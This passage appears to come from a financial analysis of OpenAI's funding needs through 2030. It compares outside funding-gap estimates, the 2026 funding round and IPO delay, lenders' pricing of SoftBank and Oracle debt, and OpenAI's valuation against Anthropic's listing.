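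If OpenAI really had $130 billion of spendable money at the start of December, it would have about $125 billion at the end of the year and $85 billion at the end of 2027. At the even rate, that would last until spring 2029, four or five months longer than the lower balance would, and OpenAI would still need to raise $108 billion by the end of 2030. If its own forecasts are roughly right, OpenAI is in no danger of running short of cash in 2027, but the balance is little guide to whether it can pay for the whole plan.

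### What outside analysts estimated

HSBC published the best-known outside estimate of OpenAI's funding gap in November 2025. Its analysts projected that the company would still be unprofitable in 2030 and would need another $207 billion by then. ITdaily's *‘OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030’* gives most of the calculation. HSBC started with the about $282 billion OpenAI would need to pay its bills up to 2030. It subtracted $26 billion in proceeds from selling AMD shares, $24 billion of undrawn debt and $17.5 billion of available liquidity, and then added a $10 billion reserve.

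These items leave a gap of $224.5 billion, which is $17.5 billion more than HSBC's figure. The difference may be capital from Nvidia, which HSBC was also counting on but for which ITdaily gives no amount.

Lichtenberg reports that HSBC's revenue forecast assumed OpenAI's consumer products would reach 44% of the world's adults by 2030, up from 10% in 2025. With about six billion adults, that would be 2.6 billion people, close to OpenAI's own target. HSBC also assumed that a growing share of users would pay and that AI companies would win part of the digital advertising market. Its $792 billion cost total included $620 billion of data-centre rent.

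| | HSBC, November 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2030 | $213 billion | $350 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure to 2030 | $792 billion | $856 billion |
| Cash needed beyond what customers pay | $282 billion | $278 billion |

When HSBC published its model, OpenAI expected to burn $69 billion from 2026 to 2030. Eight months later, OpenAI's forecast almost matched the bank's. HSBC correctly saw that the company's earlier forecast was far too low, but the close match is partly luck, because OpenAI now expects much more revenue than HSBC did. Since HSBC's model had similar computing costs but less revenue, the bank must have assumed that OpenAI would spend less on other things or pay some bills later.

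HSBC's estimate of a $207 billion funding gap is now out of date. HSBC noted that OpenAI had signed its large cloud contracts with Microsoft and Amazon without raising new capital, but the March round has since brought in up to $122 billion. If HSBC had already counted $17.5 billion of that as money from Nvidia, the new funding reduces the gap to about $100 billion. Replacing HSBC's computing bill with OpenAI's latest one adds $64 billion, raising the gap to about $165 billion. That is between the $131 billion from OpenAI's own forecasts and the $245 billion from the case with lower revenue.

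HSBC also estimated that raising the share of users who pay from 10% to 20% would add $194 billion of revenue, almost enough to close the original gap. Such a gain looks unlikely, because OpenAI itself projected a share of only 8.5% in 2030, and cheaper plans may mean each extra subscriber brings in less than HSBC assumed. Even in its optimistic cases, the bank thought OpenAI would need new capital after 2030.

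Deutsche Bank was less pessimistic and turned out to be further off. It expected OpenAI to burn about $143 billion between 2024 and 2029, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization*. That is about a fifth more than OpenAI's autumn 2025 forecast for the same six years, which adds up to $118 billion. The company's February forecast adds up to $228 billion.

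## What lenders, share prices and new investors indicate

By its own forecasts, OpenAI has to raise more than $100 billion of new money by the end of 2030. In autumn 2026 it tried to raise about $30 billion of that and found investors less eager than in March.

### The autumn funding round

OpenAI first discussed a valuation of $1.4 trillion with investors but had cut it to $1.25 trillion by 24 October, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). A week later it also lowered its fundraising target to $20 billion, of which it had secured about $11 billion. It had given investors until Friday 30 October to commit, and some reduced their allocations, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

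Investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round with Coatue, an American investment firm. Coatue does not sell chips or cloud services to OpenAI, so its money is a clearer sign of confidence than Amazon's or Nvidia's. HedgeCo.Net does not name the investors who cut back, but the timing suggests they were reacting to a sell-off in AI-linked shares. These shares fell sharply on the day of the deadline, after a week in which investors had questioned whether spending on data centres would pay off. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) also connects the smaller commitments with the sell-off. OpenAI also planned to approach rich families and individuals.

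OpenAI was still struggling to close the round in December because backers thought the price too high, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). A bad week for shares can't explain that difficulty.

The $1.25 trillion valuation was 47% above the March valuation of $852 billion. Reports disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but the difference is less than 2%. Some investors had thought even the March valuation was too high. In May, according to The Next Web (2026), sellers of existing OpenAI shares outnumbered buyers by about five to one in some private markets, and the prices under discussion implied a valuation below March's.

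OpenAI's sales had roughly doubled since March, so the new price was lower relative to sales. Investors in March paid about $35 for each dollar of annualised revenue, and the autumn price works out at $25. But investors pay $35 for a dollar of sales because they expect sales to grow quickly, and OpenAI's annualised revenue stopped growing around the end of September. Investors in a private round normally see recent results, so some of them may have known about the stall weeks before newspapers reported it.

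OpenAI has enough cash to manage without the missing $9 billion for now, so its difficulty closing the round is mainly evidence about what investors will pay.

### The listing moves to 2027

OpenAI could also raise money by selling shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets the regulator review the document before the public and competitors can read it. OpenAI said it had not decided when to list. 金融界's *OpenAI万亿IPO惊现变数！软银650亿巨额投资回报恐延期，股价狂泻13%创3个月最大跌幅* (2026) reports that the company was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing as early as the autumn.

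Less than three weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027. Its bankers had warned that volatile technology shares could put buyers off. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that SpaceX had just raised $85 billion in its own listing, and that its shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Altman also wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, and *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) presents the possible delay as a way of holding out for it.

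On 11 September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, but gave a different reason. He told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". AI agents had recently hacked websites, and a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Altman argued that OpenAI had to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

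Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wonders whether executives find it easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns. The dates support some scepticism about Altman's stated reason. OpenAI was already considering the delay in June, apparently for market reasons, and Anthropic faced the same safety worries but listed in November. Still, Altman may have meant what he said. OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work at the time, and it would be awkward to sell shares on a promise of fast growth and then slow down.

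### How lenders price the risk

A company usually borrows at a benchmark rate plus a credit spread, the extra interest a lender charges for the risk of not being repaid. The usual benchmark for dollar loans is the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR). In April SoftBank proposed to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares at about 4.25 percentage points over SOFR, or 7.88% in all, according to The Next Web. Interest would have been $788 million a year, more than half of it from the spread.

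A wider spread can mean that lenders think a borrower is more likely to default, or that they expect to recover less if it does. It can also mean that they have already lent the borrower as much as they are comfortable lending. This last reason may well apply to SoftBank, which borrowed heavily throughout 2026.

SoftBank had trouble getting the loan. Lenders didn't know how to value shares that aren't traded on an exchange, and in May SoftBank reduced its request to $6 billion. Talks then paused. They resumed when SoftBank offered to repay the loan itself if the OpenAI shares did not cover it, as The Next Web (2026) reported in July. With that guarantee, SoftBank got the full $10 billion. It signed a two-year agreement on 5 August with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Mizuho, Apollo and Sumitomo Mitsui, according to 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026).

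The guarantee means that lenders on the final loan rely mostly on SoftBank's ability to repay. The failed April version, which relied on OpenAI shares, is better evidence of how lenders view OpenAI. Outlook Business put the proposed spread on another loan, which SoftBank sought in August, at about 2.75 percentage points. SoftBank had offered 1.5 points more in April, even though collateral normally makes a loan cheaper. It looks as though lenders preferred SoftBank's promise to repay, despite its rating below investment grade, to a claim on the shares alone. The comparison is rough because the two proposals were four months apart and the April terms were never final.

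The August agreement also lets the lenders demand more cash or early repayment if OpenAI's preferred shares lose much of their value. Those shares have no daily price, so the most likely trigger is probably a new funding round at a much lower valuation. A round at $1.25 trillion would not threaten SoftBank, but one well below $852 billion could force it to find cash just when OpenAI most needed investors.

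### SoftBank's debt becomes expensive to insure

Lenders can insure themselves with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Its price changes constantly, so it tracks shifts in opinion better than the terms of occasional loans do.

| Date in 2026 | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of SoftBank debt |
|---|---|
| Start of January | about $280,000 |
| Late March | $376,000 |
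| April | about $360,000 |
| Early August | about $350,000 |
| 25 November | over $500,000 |

The spring figures come from The Paypers. The August figure and the rise since January used to calculate the first row come from 证券时报's *利空突袭，万亿巨头直线跳水，日本股市下挫* (2026). The November price was the highest since August 2009, according to BriefTea's *SoftBank credit risk hits highest since 2009 on OpenAI worries*.

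If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a common assumption, insurance at 5% a year covers the expected losses when the annual chance of default is 8.3% (5% divided by 0.6). At January's price, the chance is 4.7%. The real chances are probably lower than both figures, because sellers want a profit for taking the risk. The price passed $500,000 eight days before the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's sales had stalled, so that report can't have caused the rise.

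SoftBank's shareholders were much more optimistic than its lenders in the spring. The Paypers notes that SoftBank's shares had risen about 31.5% in the year to April, while the cost of insuring its debt was close to a one-year high. Both groups could have been right, because shareholders take the gain if OpenAI multiplies in value, while lenders get only their interest. Lenders therefore focus more on what happens if OpenAI does badly.

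The rating agency S&P took a calmer view of SoftBank than the swap market did. On 16 July it moved SoftBank's outlook from negative back to stable and kept its rating at BB+, one step below investment grade, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). A negative outlook warns that a rating might be lowered. S&P made that decision before Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and before OpenAI's sales stalled. Despite the stable outlook, S&P analyst Makiko Yoshimura described OpenAI as very fragile, citing fierce competition and the risk that AI technology would change.

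Banks also kept lending to SoftBank, though not cheaply. Twenty-one new lenders joined its bridge loan in July, and the loan it closed in September was larger than it had first sought, Business Standard reports.

### Oracle, CoreWeave and Meta

S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB− on 9 July, one step above SoftBank's and the lowest that still counts as investment grade. 界面新闻's *标普下调甲骨文信用评级至“BBB-”，称AI基础设施投资加大信用风险* (2026) reports that the outlook is stable. S&P expected Oracle's capital spending to reach $95 billion by 2027, up from an earlier forecast of $60 billion, and named OpenAI as a key credit risk. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* (2026). S&P noted that if OpenAI failed, Oracle would be less able than Amazon, Google and Microsoft to use spare data centres for its own work.

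Bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). Another downgrade would make this worse, because some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell. If Oracle refinanced all of its $129.5 billion of borrowings at an interest rate one percentage point higher, it would pay an extra $1.3 billion a year.

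CoreWeave was paying high rates well before these doubts appeared. In July 2025 it sold bonds that paid 9% and announced a $2.6 billion loan at 4 percentage points over SOFR, to buy equipment for its OpenAI contract. That spread is close to what SoftBank offered for its loan against OpenAI shares. CoreWeave's newer loans may cost more or less, since it has grown a lot and has other customers.

Suppliers' borrowing costs matter to OpenAI because they affect the rent it pays. A data centre costs about $50 billion per gigawatt, so if the owner borrows the whole amount, one extra percentage point of interest adds $500 million a year. That is about 4% of the $13.3 billion a year that OpenAI may be paying Oracle for each gigawatt. Oracle probably has to absorb any increase on a contract it has already signed, but suppliers can charge more in new contracts.

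Lenders also worry about companies that don't depend on OpenAI. At the end of October, S&P gave Meta a negative outlook because of its AI spending, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). Meta's rating is AA−, six steps above Oracle's.

### The government backstop

OpenAI had been looking for cheaper credit for at least a year. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 5 November 2025, Friar said the company wanted banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She said a federal "backstop", or guarantee, would lower the cost of borrowing and let companies borrow more against the same equipment.

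She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI companies. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

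Friar's economics were sound. If a guarantee persuaded lenders to finance 80% of a $50 billion data centre instead of 60%, its owners would have to put in $10 billion instead of $20 billion. A spread two percentage points lower would also save $800 million a year on the $40 billion loan. The idea was so unpopular because taxpayers would bear the risk in place of the lenders.

The episode suggests that OpenAI's finance chief thought private lenders were charging too much, or lending too little, for construction on the scale the company wanted. Critics took it as a sign that OpenAI expected to need rescuing, but it is weaker evidence of that.

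### SoftBank's fall in June

SoftBank's shares fell 13% on 26 June, the day after the report that OpenAI might delay its listing. It was their worst day since August 2024, according to 杨 in *OpenAI推迟IPO重创软银！650亿美元敞口面临流动性大考，股价暴跌13%创两年最大*. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, said the delay naturally dampened hopes that a listing would give SoftBank's largest investments a public price.

But the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index, fell 4.2% the same day as investors sold technology companies across Asia. If SoftBank normally moved in line with the index, the OpenAI news would account for about nine percentage points of its fall. If it normally moved twice as much, which is plausible for an indebted technology investor, the news would account for fewer than five.

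In early August SoftBank was worth about $190 billion, so a fall of five to nine points comes to roughly $9 billion to $17 billion. SoftBank was on course to own 13% of OpenAI, worth $111 billion at the March price. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would value that stake about $10 billion lower if the listing came a year later. So the delay could explain much of the fall even if nobody had changed their mind about what OpenAI was worth.

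SoftBank's shares fell sharply again on 14 September, the first trading day after Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026. *OpenAI sagt IPO überraschend ab, Softbank taumelt in Tokio* (2026) calls it the worst fall in three months. A second fall on similar news makes a link between the news and the share price more convincing, but Amodei had also called for slower AI development that weekend, which could have hurt any company invested in AI.

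### The fall in AI shares on 4 December

The fall in share prices on 4 December, when Nvidia lost 8% and CoreWeave 12%, is much harder to interpret as evidence about OpenAI. Forlini attributes it both to the report of OpenAI's flat sales and to the previous day's Senate hearing, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced accusations of carelessness with sensitive chips.

CoreWeave's larger fall could have happened without any news about OpenAI, one of its main customers. CoreWeave is smaller than Nvidia, carries a lot of debt and fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. If its shares usually move one and a half times as much as Nvidia's, an 8% fall in Nvidia would produce a 12% fall in CoreWeave. That ratio is an assumption, but not an extreme one.

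Anthropic's shares barely moved that day. Investors may have expected it to gain the customers OpenAI was losing, which could have offset a general fall in AI shares. Or they may have thought that neither event affected Anthropic much. Minute-by-minute prices would show whether the selling began with the hearing or with the report.

### Anthropic's share offering as a comparison

Anthropic listed on 19 November, while OpenAI was still trying to complete its round. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, as Terrats reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they were 45% above it.

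Investors who put $81 billion into one AI company evidently had doubts about OpenAI in particular, not the whole industry. OpenAI's third-quarter results, which were much weaker than Anthropic's, give them good reason for doubt.

The comparison has weaknesses. Buyers of Anthropic's shares can sell them on any trading day, whereas OpenAI's investors may have to wait until 2027 or later. OpenAI's deadline also fell during a sell-off, three weeks before Anthropic listed. Some investors may have held back from OpenAI to save money for Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's success partly caused OpenAI's difficulty.

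Price may explain more than any of these. The table compares each company's value with its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Anthropic's figures are based on its first-day valuation.

| | Value | Revenue at the third-quarter pace | Value per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, price sought in the autumn | $1,250 billion | $40 billion | $31 |
| Anthropic, offer price | about $1,500 billion | $68 billion | $22 |
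| Anthropic, 4 December | about $2,170 billion | $68 billion | $32 |

OpenAI was asking for a much higher valuation per dollar of sales than Anthropic did three weeks later, even though Anthropic was close to breaking even. At the multiple of sales Anthropic asked for, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, slightly more than its March valuation. Anthropic counts some sales through partners more generously than OpenAI does, and correcting for that would raise OpenAI's figure to about $960 billion.

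Optimists can point out that Anthropic's buyers soon paid $32, so OpenAI's price was not absurd by December's standards. But by then OpenAI had gone two months without growth. OpenAI might have filled the round quickly at $900 billion, which would suggest that investors objected to the price and not the company.

A lower valuation would leave OpenAI's existing owners with a smaller share of the company, but it would not make the company's plan impossible. To raise $131 billion in one sale, OpenAI would have to give new investors about 9% of the company if it were worth $1.25 trillion before the sale, or about 13% if it were worth $880 billion.
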